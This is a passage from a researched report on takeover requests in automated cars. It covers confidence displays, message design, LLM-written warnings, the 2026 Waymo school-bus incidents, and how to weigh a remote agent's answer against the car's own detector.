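| Gerber and colleagues | Ratings by 18 experts | Beside the video | Video alone |
| Rezvani and colleagues | Staged handovers | Over the dashboard | Countdown alone |
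| Faltaous and colleagues | Mostly a computer-generated wave | Above the tablet | Different ranges of reading |
| Driessen | A fixed limit on sensor range | Belt | No signal until sure |

How much warning people get probably matters most. The heartbeat was at its fastest for 40 seconds before the request, and the Toronto bars were falling for at least 26 seconds before a failure, so people had time to look up and work out what was happening. A confidence display can do little about a hazard that appears a second or two before impact. Hopkins's "unpredictable" failures don't contradict this, because they were unpredictable only to someone watching the road, and the bars fell as early as they did before a junction.

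Warnings may also help more when the road gives no clue that a failure is coming. Without a display, Hopkins's participants used the tablet 36% less in the half-minute before predictable failures than before unpredictable ones, presumably because they saw the junction coming. Adding the bars reduced tablet use by 40% before unpredictable failures but made no significant difference before predictable ones. However, this evidence is mixed, because the bars led participants to take over earlier by about the same amount in both cases.

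A display close to the person's other task may be easy to notice but give them no reason to look up. Gerber's bars were beside the video, and people kept watching the video. One of Faltaous's participants said of the lights above the tablet, "It was easier to shift my eyes directly to the road". The heartbeat was further from the tablet and got people to look up, but they also spent time looking at the heartbeat. None of these experiments tested the same display in different positions, so the effect of position is still a plausible guess.

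Busy people don't seem to benefit from fine gradations of confidence. Most of Faltaous's participants (70%) could tell only red, yellow and green apart, which they read as "take over", "pay attention" and "all good". But Kunze's heartbeat display had four main levels, and people's trust and tablet use changed step by step as the fog thickened. The display had both a number and an animation, and nobody tested the two separately, so it is unclear which one people used.

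A driver who is shown a number also has to decide how high a risk is worth acting on. Faltaous and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 90% of people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. A driver who did this with a 20% risk of a hazard would act one time in five. If missing a hazard is 19 times as bad as intervening needlessly, as in the earlier example, the driver should act every time. The average harm would then be 0.8 times that of a needless intervention, compared with 3.2 times if the driver acted one time in five. The Toronto display reduced this problem with a red line that showed people when to take over.

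### Would a real car's confidence work as well?

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the display would show. Gerber and colleagues asked 18 experts to watch a drive and turn a mouse wheel as the drive became more or less stable, then averaged their ratings. Four experts rated how hard the scene would be for a machine to perceive and four how hard it would be for a machine to make decisions, but five rated human decision-making and five the general driving environment. The average may be a fair measure of how complicated the road looked, but it was not a car's estimate of its own chance of failing.

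Faltaous and colleagues went further and deliberately made the display unrelated to the car's performance. In the main stretches of their experiment, the car made 3 mistakes in every 10 overtaking situations, whether the lights showed a reliability of 10–50% or 50–90%. Nearly all the participants said, correctly, that the car drove no better in one stretch than another. But they also said that they trusted it more when the lights were reddish, meant to show low reliability, perhaps because the car did better than the lights led them to expect. The researchers did not report how well people intervened, but these questionnaire answers suggest that a badly calibrated display can shift trust in a direction its designer did not intend.

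A real monitor would be wrong much more often than the displays in the experiments that measured takeovers. In the Toronto experiment, every drop in the bars meant that a failure was coming. On a road where 1 moment in 1,000 is hazardous, the uncertainty flag that Sima and colleagues built would be right only about once in every 385 times it went off. After hundreds of false alarms, drivers would probably stop looking up, and the 2-second advantage might disappear.

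Advani and colleagues found that real monitors also miss failures. Neither the heartbeat experiment nor the Toronto one included a failure that followed a reassuring reading, so both measured the benefit of a display that never misses a failure.

Pausing the video instead of displaying a number would make false alarms less dangerous, but it would not remove these problems. A needless pause only interrupts the film for a few seconds, so the car can pause it even when the risk is fairly low. But if Sima's monitor flagged safe moments on an ordinary trip as often as it did in testing, the film would be paused for about a quarter of the journey, and many owners would look for a way to switch the monitor off.

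## What else should the message say, and when?

A falling confidence reading may get a driver to look up, but it doesn't show what to look for. An icon can mark the hazard, and a message could also explain why the car needs help or tell the driver what to do. The designer must also decide how early the message should come.

### Four messages about one blocked lane

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane while its driver reads. The car detects roadworks blocking the lane 7 seconds ahead.

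| Message | What the driver still has to work out | Rough time before the driver acts |
|---|---|---|
| A tone | What is wrong, where it is, what to do and whether there is room | 2 to 3 seconds |
| "Right lane blocked" | What to do and whether there is room | Perhaps a few tenths of a second less |
| "Can't read lane markings" | Where the problem is, what to do and whether there is room | No less than with a tone, and possibly more |
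| "Brake" | Whether braking is right and how close the traffic behind is | As little as 1.5 seconds, if the driver obeys without checking |

The time for the tone comes from Gold and colleagues' simulator. The other times are estimates, because researchers have tended to compare only some of these messages at a time. Drivers in Gold's simulator took about 1.5 seconds to get their hands on the wheel, so a better message probably couldn't have saved more than 0.6 seconds with a 5-second warning, or 1.4 seconds with a 7-second one. A message can probably help more by improving the driver's choice, since people in Lu's thesis experiment often chose wrongly even when they had time to look.

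Speech also takes time. At 150 words a minute, a sentence of more than five to seven words would still be playing when the average driver in Gold's simulator began to brake or steer. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a few drivers waited for a warning sound to finish before taking over, which led to a simulated accident.

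### Explaining what is happening

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had 64 students drive a simulated 12 km route. The car braked by itself for sudden obstacles such as debris and jaywalkers. About a second before braking, it played "Car is braking" (a "how" message), "Obstacle ahead" (a "why" message), both combined, or no message, depending on the student's group.

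Of six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding, only the number of times students ran over the edge of the road differed significantly. Those who heard only "Car is braking" did so 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard the combined message. "Obstacle ahead" alone made no difference compared with silence.

This is fairly weak evidence for the combined message. If none of the messages had any effect, and the six measures were independent, there would still be about a 6% chance of at least one result this strong. It is also odd that a message about braking would mainly affect steering. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive. That is plausible. However, the students were driving throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the messages would affect someone who has to stop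 reading a book and take over.

The students liked "Obstacle ahead" best, but they left the road least often with the combined message, which also made them the most anxious.

Colley and Gruler's team tested how much detail a takeover request should give. They showed 225 people online a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks on a highway. One group got no warning. The other eight got a takeover request 11 seconds before the video ended, with one of four levels of detail. The request appeared on screen with a warning sound, and four of these groups also heard speech. The simplest version had a countdown and a request to take over. The next added the reason, "Roadwork ahead". A third added facts such as the distance and the speed limit, and the most detailed also highlighted objects in the scene.

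Afterwards, participants had to recall the number of people at the roadworks, the speed limit, the colour of the vehicle in front and whether their car had overtaken a truck. Those who got no warning averaged 1.72 correct answers out of four. The other groups averaged between 1.12 and 1.84, and none did significantly better than the group with no warning. Groups that got more detailed messages tended to score higher, but those messages gave the speed limit, which was one of the answers.

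The warnings had a much larger effect on how well informed people felt. Participants without a warning rated the car 2.4 out of 5 for warning them sufficiently, while the other groups rated it between 3.6 and 4.3. People who saw the most detailed display without speech thought they understood the situation better than those with no warning did. Yet both groups averaged 1.72 correct answers, so feeling well informed is evidently a poor measure of what someone knows.

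Nobody in this study had to drive, and everyone was instructed to follow the whole journey attentively, so the warnings probably didn't need to bring anyone's attention back to the road. The study therefore suggests that extra detail adds little for someone who is already watching, but it is much weaker evidence about a driver who is reading.

In both experiments, the "reason" was something on the road, which is more useful to a driver steering around cones than an explanation of why the software can't handle them. Explaining the software's weakness may help more later, because a driver who learns that the car fails at roadworks can expect trouble at the next ones. But explanations can also delay a driver's response. Colley and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a "Fog" alert made drivers more comfortable but slower to take over.

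### Telling the driver what to do

An instruction could save the driver from having to choose a manoeuvre. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, cite an experiment in which early sounds and images explaining a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and a longer time to collision. Another experiment used augmented reality to colour the road, with red showing where not to drive and green showing where it was safe. Drivers steered more consistently with green, according to Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*

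A car that can identify the right manoeuvre can often perform it without instructing the driver. In the example, the car has room to stop by itself, so there is little reason to tell the driver to brake. An instruction makes more sense if the car can identify the manoeuvre but can't perform it, perhaps because a part has failed. "Move left" is riskier than "brake" because it is safe only if the car has checked the next lane correctly, and the driver may not have time to look. Airliners give pilots instructions to avoid collisions, but pilots train to follow them.

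### Sound, vibration and pictures

A tone or a vibration can reach a driver who is looking at a tablet, and a sound can also show where the hazard is. Cortens, Nonnecke and Trick tested this in *Effect of Alert Presentation Mode and Hazard Direction on Driver Takeover* with 87 drivers aged 18 to 27, who did Sudoku puzzles while a simulated car drove at 80 km/h. The hazard was either roadworks ahead or a vehicle approaching from one side, and the drivers had 2.5 seconds to avoid it. A buzz came from the direction of the hazard. Half the drivers also saw a picture of their car projected near the windscreen, with the dangerous side marked in red.

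Drivers who saw the picture gripped the wheel 0.27 seconds sooner on average and rated their own performance higher. But they were no quicker to act after gripping the wheel, and about the same share took evasive action (82%, compared with 80% of those who only heard the sound). The experiment can't show how much it helps to know where the hazard is, because the sound gave both groups that information.

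Nearly all the drivers (99%) took evasive action at the roadworks, compared with 79% for hazards from the left and 65% for those from the right. Yet they answered fewer questions about the traffic situation correctly at the roadworks than for the side hazards. People can evidently respond to an obstacle straight ahead without understanding much about their surroundings. Information about location probably matters more when the danger comes from the side.

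Vibration can also show direction, as Driessen's belt did, and noise can't drown it out. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) is about reminders that combine sound with smell.

Augmented reality can put a marker on the hazard itself. Colley and Krauß's team tested four displays on 20 people, who rode as passengers in virtual reality while a child, a blind person or a dog crossed in front of the car. One display outlined whatever was crossing, and another showed a warning on the windscreen. A third lit up a strip in the direction of the hazard, and the fourth coloured each object according to the priority the car gave it. Each person also rode once without any display.

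All four displays increased trust and made people feel safer, by similar amounts. The car drove the same way every time, but people rated its braking higher with the outline or the windscreen warning than with no display. They were also more willing to leave it in control. Some of this extra trust may have been deserved, because people underestimated how far away the car could recognise hazards. The displays came on at 17 metres, but people guessed about 4.5 metres without a display and about 9.4 metres with the outline. A display that increases trust without making the car safer could still do harm if people already trust the car too much. Nobody had to take control, so the study can't show whether any of the displays would help with a takeover.

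*Rebuilding Driver Situation Awareness through the use of Augmented Reality* (Rodrigues, 2024) proposes showing the warning wherever the driver is looking, such as on a side window. This should help most when the driver has turned away from the dashboard, though a tone might work as well and cost less.

### Explaining before the request

If a driver has no time to listen to an explanation during a takeover, the car could give it beforehand. Wiehr's team tested this in a simulator with 23 people aged 21 to 29, who played a number game on a tablet as the car approached roadworks. A beep 15 seconds before the roadworks signalled that they had to take over. Each person tried all four versions below, ranked them from 1 (best) to 4, and rated how rushed they felt on a 20-point scale.

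| Version | 30 seconds before the roadworks | 15 seconds before | Average rank | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Explanation | Nothing | Beep, then explanation | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Advance notice | Notice that a request was coming | Beep | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Advance notice and explanation | Notice with explanation | Beep | 1.7 | 5.4 |

People clearly preferred advance notice, but adding an explanation to it did not significantly change the ranking. The explanations were also long. One was a 35-word warning about an erratic red car, including its three lane changes and speculation that its driver might be ill or drunk. At a normal speaking rate, it would take about 14 seconds, almost all the time available for the takeover. One participant, who heard the explanation after the beep, said, "I forgot because the explanation distracted me."

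These results show only what people preferred, because Wiehr and colleagues do not report how quickly or how well people took over. The pandemic also cut short the study, which was meant to include 48 people. Other research on attitudes had similar results. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* reports that explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a dissertation based on four experiments, two of them on public roads, found that drivers strongly preferred advance alerts but that too much information overwhelmed them.

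On a motorway, this much notice would have to come from a map or other vehicles, so the car may have data about upcoming roadworks long before it can determine whether it can handle them.

### Asking the driver to look first

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, dealt with this uncertainty by splitting the warning in two. When the car nears a place where it may need help, it issues a "monitoring request" for the driver to look at the road while the car continues to drive. It then issues a takeover request only if it detects something it can't handle.

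They tested the idea in a simulator with 41 people and analyzed the data from 38 of them. The participants played games on a tablet while the car drove at 50 km/h through a town with five zebra crossings, and pedestrians stepped out at two of them. On one drive, a gong and the words "Please monitor" came 12 seconds before each crossing. If there were pedestrians, a takeover request followed 7 seconds later, when the car was 5 seconds away from hitting them. On another drive, participants got only the takeover request.

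| Average when pedestrians crossed | With monitoring request | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 0.4 s before the takeover request | 2.6 s after it |
| Started braking | 1.9 s after it | 2.3 s after it |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 2.6 s |

Drivers who got the monitoring request braked 0.44 seconds sooner. Lu and colleagues calculate that braking hard for that extra time would slow the car by another 13 km/h. In 61 of 68 cases, drivers were already looking at the road when the takeover request came. Of the 38 drivers, 31 preferred the system to takeover requests alone, and the group found the drive less demanding with it. The system that most drivers preferred was therefore also the one they performed better with, which was not the case in Koo's experiment.

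The comparison was between 12 and 5 seconds' notice, so it doesn't show that two messages are better than a single early one. But if the car had asked for a takeover 12 seconds before every crossing, three out of five takeovers would have been unnecessary.

A monitoring request warns drivers that they may have to take over, but it doesn't give them a probability. In this experiment, a takeover request followed 40% of monitoring requests, but drivers didn't need to know that or decide whether 40% was high enough to justify braking. The message told them to look, and they could then decide whether to act based on what they saw or on the takeover request. People who respond to a 20% risk by acting one time in five would probably do better with this kind of message than with a percentage on a screen.

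A needless prompt to look up is also much less disruptive than needless braking, so a car can issue one when the probability of a hazard is much lower. Suppose a needless prompt is a hundredth as bad as needless braking, and being ready prevents half the harm a hazard would otherwise cause. If a missed hazard is 19 times as bad as needless braking, as in the earlier example, a prompt is worthwhile whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 0.1%, compared with 5% for braking.

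At that threshold, however, only about one request in a thousand would be followed by a hazard, and drivers would stop looking up long before that hazard came. This "cry-wolf" effect is the main drawback of unneeded requests, and Lu and colleagues cite two driving studies that found it. In their own experiment, drivers braked needlessly only once in 114 requests with no pedestrians, but each drive lasted just 14 minutes, which was too short to measure the effect.

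Unneeded requests also take up the driver's time. If a town had a crossing every 500 metres, a car at 50 km/h would reach one every 36 seconds. If the driver had to watch the road for 12 seconds each time, that would take up a third of the journey and defeat much of the purpose of a Level 3 car. Requests to watch the road are better suited to rarer places, such as roadworks on a motorway.

In a final drive, the car gave a monitoring request but no takeover request when pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit them while looking at the road with their hands on the wheel. All three said they had relied on getting a takeover request, even though they had been told it would come only if the car detected the event. The others started braking about half a second later than they had at the previous crossing with a takeover request. As in the Volvo experiment, people had learned to expect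 the car to handle the problem or at least warn them. "Brake if you see someone" might be a better message than "Please monitor", but this experiment didn't test it.

### Messages written by language models

Researchers wrote all of these messages in advance. A language model could instead write one to fit the scene, perhaps mentioning the roadworks, the lorry alongside and the phone in the driver's hand. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (Inoshita, 2026) presents a system that does this to warn drivers about their own condition. Software uses camera images to classify the traffic, the car's movement, and the driver's emotion and behaviour. It combines these classifications into a risk score, then passes both to a language model, which writes the warning.

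Inoshita tested five models on 213 recorded scenes. A set of rules and another language model scored the messages for qualities such as relevance, tone and length, and no drivers heard them. Fixed messages chosen at random from a short list got the best overall score, 0.795, compared with 0.790 for the best language model. The model that wrote the most relevant messages beat the fixed ones on relevance by 9%.

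The overall score is a poor guide to whether a message would help anyone. Deliberately irrelevant sentences averaged 0.677, while GPT-5-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored only 0.653, mainly because it wrote longer messages. Penalizing length is still reasonable, because GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 12 to 14 words and would take about 5 seconds to say, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for the smaller models' 5 to 8 words.

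The model also takes time to generate a message. FleetAgent, the system for remote operators described earlier, took 4.4 seconds on average to respond. A car with the same delay would travel 147 metres at 120 km/h before the message began. In the roadworks example, a 12-word message would then finish about two seconds after the car reached the cones. A small model in the car could be faster, but a fixed tone would still be better for the urgent part. Generated text makes more sense for advance notice, when the car has half a minute to prepare it.

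False statements are a bigger problem. The recognition software in Inoshita's system was right 82.7% of the time on average across its four tasks. If its errors were independent, it would get at least one task wrong more than half the time, and the language model would then work from a false statement. When Inoshita deliberately gave GPT-5-mini the wrong emotion, the tone or the stated risk level changed in more than half of its messages. If the software mistook a tired driver for an angry one, the driver might hear advice to calm down when they needed to rest.

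The system also gives milder warnings when its confidence is lower. It multiplies the risk of each thing it recognises by its confidence, so a driver who seems to be dozing adds half as much to the risk score at 50% confidence as at 100%. But a 50% chance that the driver is asleep justifies a loud alarm, because failing to wake a sleeping driver would be far worse than startling one who was only blinking.

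Language models can add errors by stating things that were not in the data they received. Inoshita cites a 2026 study that identified 129 categories of failure, including legal and social failures, in driving assistants based on language models. These assistants may be more useful for keeping drivers alert between emergencies. Inoshita cites another 2026 study in which conversation with such an assistant helped tired drivers stay vigilant. However, a 2025 experiment found that an assistant's conversational style can affect how much it distracts drivers.

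## What happens when the system or the person is wrong?

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. A remote agent answered the car's query about the bus incorrectly, and the car drove past. The agent's mistake set the car moving again, whereas in the Volvo experiment and the Tempe crash, people failed to correct a machine's mistake.

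### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives the order of events. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

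Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to its right, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It has not said what the agent saw, how long the agent looked, which answers the software offered, or why the software accepted the agent's answer. It also has not said whether the agent's screen showed the car's own estimate or how high that estimate was. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB says only that one came after the other.

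The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wonders whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because the typical delay is a fraction of a second and both the car and the bus were stopped. Glare is a better guess, because the car was facing east shortly after sunrise, but the NTSB reports only clear weather and daylight.

### The investigations and recalls

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus at a side street, then drove around the front of the bus and past its stop arm, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

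NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for a series of such incidents. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved off. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17 and filed the recall on December 10.

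The January failure looks different, because the car sent a question and moved only after it got an answer. An update that stops a car from trying to get out of a bus's way would not stop it from acting on a wrong "No". Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Shepardson reports that Waymo refused the district's request to stay off the roads around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

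On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It is unclear how many involved a remote agent.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can only cite violations they learn about. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

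Waymo also says its cars pass school buses less often than human drivers do. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, roughly estimates that their record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Any comparison depends on how many human violations go unrecorded. At least four human drivers seem to have passed the bus on East Oltorf Street before the Waymo car did. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

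When Waymo filed its recall over closed freeway lanes on November 20, it also recalled 4,488 vehicles because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars at the school buses had also recognised a reason to stop and then moved off too soon.

### What was wrong with the question?

No investigator has yet assessed the wording of the question, so any criticism of it is analysis and not a finding.

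"Is this a school bus with active signals?" is a closed question, one that allows only yes or no, but it asks about two things. The car can get the same "No" for different reasons. The agent might think that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its lights are off. The agent might also be unable to make out the lights and be using software that offers no way to say "I can't tell".

The question also omits what the car will do next. An agent who thinks they are labelling a picture may take less care than one who knows that "No" will send a car past a line of children. A better version might be "Are this bus's red lights flashing?", with "can't tell" as a third answer and a note that the car will pass the bus if the agent answers no.

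Another option is to tell the agent what the car has detected: "The car has detected flashing red lights. Is that wrong?" The agent is then less likely to deny the lights carelessly, because doing so means contradicting a specific claim. The drawback is that agents may agree with the car when it is wrong. Agreeing too readily only makes the car wait if it has wrongly detected flashing lights, but sends it past the bus if it has missed the lights and reports none.

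If the car showed its estimate only when it favoured stopping, agents would soon learn that no message means the car estimates that the way is clear. It would probably be better to ask the agent first, then show the estimate only if it conflicts with the answer. The first answer would then be independent of the estimate, and the agent would look again when the two disagree.

Waymo's letter to Markey describes a different remedy, in which an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses their certification and must retrain before returning to live work. This may make that agent more careful, but it doesn't change the question the next agent will get.

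### Combining a confident detector with a fallible answer

Suppose half of the buses in cars' queries have active signals. The car's detector misclassifies 5% of buses with active signals and 5% of those without, so when it reports active signals, it is right 95% of the time. The agent is also wrong 5% of the time, independently of the detector.

The detector reports active signals and the agent says "No". The odds that the signals are active start at 19 to 1. The agent says "No" for 5% of active buses and 95% of inactive ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 1/19. So

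posterior odds = 19 × 1/19 = 1

and the chance that the signals are active is 50%. An answer from a person who is right 95% of the time has turned near certainty into a coin toss, but it has not shown that the bus is safe to pass. If illegally passing a bus is 19 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance is above 5%. Even an agent who is right 99% of the time would only bring it down to 16%.

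A second "No" from an agent with the same 5% error rate would bring it down to exactly 5%, the point where waiting and going are equally good. That holds only if the two agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful when both are watching the same video.

The weight the answer deserves depends on the car's own estimate. If its detector had put the chance at 50%, a single "No" would have lowered it to 5%. The NTSB has not published the car's estimate, so nobody outside the investigation can tell which of these cases is closer to what happened.

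The ratio of 19 is surely too low here. A bus usually finishes loading within about a minute, and a child may be crossing in front of it. With a higher ratio, two mistaken agents would not be enough to move the car.

### When people follow a wrong message

The Waymo car followed a wrong message from a person. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse, called automation bias, in which people follow a system even when other evidence contradicts it.

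In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid is wrong. Students in a simple flight simulation had to respond to events shown on gauges, and half of them also had an automated aid that prompted them. The gauges were always right, but the aid sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Students with the aid responded to about 59% of the events it missed, compared with about 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

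Drivers make the first of these errors when a silent car seems to have everything under control. Three drivers in Lu's experiment with monitoring requests made it when no takeover request came. Telling remote agents how the car has assessed the situation risks causing the second error. Students in a laboratory had little at stake, so the rates themselves may not apply to trained staff.

Warning people that a system makes mistakes seems to help less than letting them experience some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people manage faults in a simulated process-control plant with an aid that diagnosed the faults. People whose training had included a few wrong diagnoses checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, but this did not fully protect them from following a wrong diagnosis. A remote-assistance company could do something similar by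 mixing recorded cases with known answers into its agents' queue, some with a false suggestion attached. It could also use these cases to measure each agent's error rate for the calculation above.

### False alarms and misses

A system that gives too many false warnings can make people respond less well to its warnings, which is called the cry-wolf effect. In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (2003), Bliss and Acton gave people in a driving simulator collision alarms that were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and drivers responded better to the more reliable alarms. Some drivers still crashed after alarms that were always right, so false alarms don't explain every crash.

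The effect of a false alarm also depends on whether the driver can understand why it happened. Lees and Lee found that random alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them less likely to act on later warnings, while unnecessary alarms that drivers could understand increased trust and made them more likely to act. A car that brakes for nothing the driver can see may therefore lose much more credibility than one that brakes for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb.

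Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on as normal when it is quiet. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed hazards to reduce only reliance. For example, a driver whose car often misses hazards should watch the road more but still respond to an alarm.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the independence of compliance and reliance*. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while using an imperfect alarm to monitor a system. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, as expected. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did, probably because people notice every false alarm and come to regard the whole device as poor.

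The students' alarms failed often enough that the students learned the pattern within a session, and people start checking for themselves when misses are that common. A driver whose system misses one hazard a year has no such reason to check, and the first miss may be fatal. The students' results therefore don't show that a car's designer should prefer misses.

Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies in 2007 and found that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time tends to be worse than no aid. This popular rule of thumb needs similar caution. The alarm in the earlier worked example is right about 95% of the time overall, well above the 70% threshold, but only about 2% of its alarms are genuine, and drivers judge an alarm mainly by what happens when it sounds.

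### How trust recovers after an error

People regain trust in a machine fairly quickly after a fault if nothing else goes wrong. In a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Their trust fell when a pump developed a fault, and fell further when the fault was larger, but then recovered gradually.

In *The More You Know*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in simulated cars. Trust rose during the first part of the drive, dropped after a malfunction and recovered during the error-free driving that followed. A takeover request also lowered trust temporarily, even though such requests are part of how the car is supposed to work. In a second experiment, trust did not drop after a malfunction among people who had received fuller information about the system beforehand.

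A few minutes without a fault are very weak evidence of how often a car fails, yet the experiment suggests that drivers who have just seen a failure soon stop acting on what they learned. This return of trust is usually presented as good news, because people who permanently distrust a sound system lose its benefits. Explaining a limitation beforehand may keep trust steady, but safety depends on whether the driver then watches more closely where the limitation applies.

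Companies face the same problem with their own repairs. Koopman asks how anyone can be confident in a fix after earlier ones have failed. A month without incidents after a software update is weak evidence that the fix worked, unless the fleet encountered enough school buses that month to reveal the fault if it remained.

### Who should win a disagreement?

When the person and the system disagree, a designer can let the person decide, let the system decide, or require whichever action is safer. Another option is to ask a second agent whenever the first disagrees with the detector, then follow the majority. The table compares the expected results of these four rules in the bus example, for 1,000 requests, half of them about buses with active signals.

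| Rule | Illegal passes | Needless waits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prevails | 25 | 25 | 500C |
| The detector prevails | 25 | 25 | 500C |
| The car waits unless both say the signals are off | 1 | 49 | 73C |
| A second agent settles disagreements | 4 | 4 | 73C |

Here C is the penalty for a needless wait, and the penalty for an illegal pass is 19C. The last two rules have the same total penalty at this ratio, but waiting becomes the better rule if an illegal pass is any worse. The second agent prevents most of the needless waits and adds about a tenth to the agents' work, since the first agent and the detector disagree on 9.5% of requests.

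These gains depend entirely on the agent and the detector making independent mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, every rule would result in 500C of harm. The advantage of caution also depends on waiting being less harmful than passing. If the two were equally harmful, all four rules except the one with a second agent would do equally well. Waiting may be nearly that harmful when a stopped car blocks an ambulance. The cars in Waymo's recall passed buses because of a feature meant to keep them out of other vehicles' way.

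In a Level 2 car, the person can usually override the automation by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. This protects against a system that is confidently wrong, but it also lets a driver override one that is right, as happened with FSD in the fatal Tesla crash. In the last second before a collision, the system has to take priority because it can brake before the person has understood the problem. Pilots are similarly required to follow collision warnings. The importance of that rule became clear in 2002, when two airliners collided over Überlingen after their crews followed conflicting instructions.

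Choosing the safer action works only if everyone can agree in advance which action is safer. Staying stopped for a bus is an easy case. If the driver steers left around an obstacle while the car steers right, neither is clearly safer, and averaging the two steering inputs would send the car into the obstacle.

It is probably best for the system to handle imminent collisions and for a person to have the greater say about what a scene means when there is time to ask. Either should be able to keep a safely stopped car where it is, but moving it should require both to agree.

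### Do vehicles reject unsafe advice?

The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, in effect promising that the system would overrule a person who is wrong. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance.

The Austin incident disproves the broadest version of the promise, because the car acted on a wrong answer, illegally and next to children. But the companies' more detailed statements are narrower. Waymo wrote in its letter that its system is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", based on conditions at the time. The agent in Austin only answered a factual question, and the software chose the path itself.

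A collision check might not have caught the error either, because the lane ahead may well have been clear. Waymo stressed in its recall report that its sensors could still detect and avoid people while a car passed a bus. But the law requires drivers to stop because a child may step out from where nobody can see them yet.

Even better engineering won't let a car detect every wrong answer, because a car that could do so wouldn't need the agent. It queries the agent about whether a bus has active signals because it may not be able to tell. But it can weight the answer according to the agent's record, and stay stopped while its own detector still reports flashing lights. The NTSB's final report may show whether Waymo's software did anything like this.

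Waymo wrote its letter on February 17, five weeks after the incident and two weeks before the NTSB described it publicly. Markey had asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined, saying the information was confidential.

Waymo says it checks with every software release that its system works as designed, but the letter gives no rate at which its cars accept bad advice. A company could measure this by feeding its software deliberately wrong answers in simulation. The test would have to cover wrong facts and permissions as well as wrong paths, and include cases in which the agent and the sensors make the same mistake. By the rule of three, 3,000 wrong answers without one unsafe movement would show with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe movements was below about 1 in 1,000 for cases like those tested. Because a car that never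 moved would also pass this test, the company would need to report how often the car refused good advice as well.

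## The same problem in aircraft, hospitals and software agents

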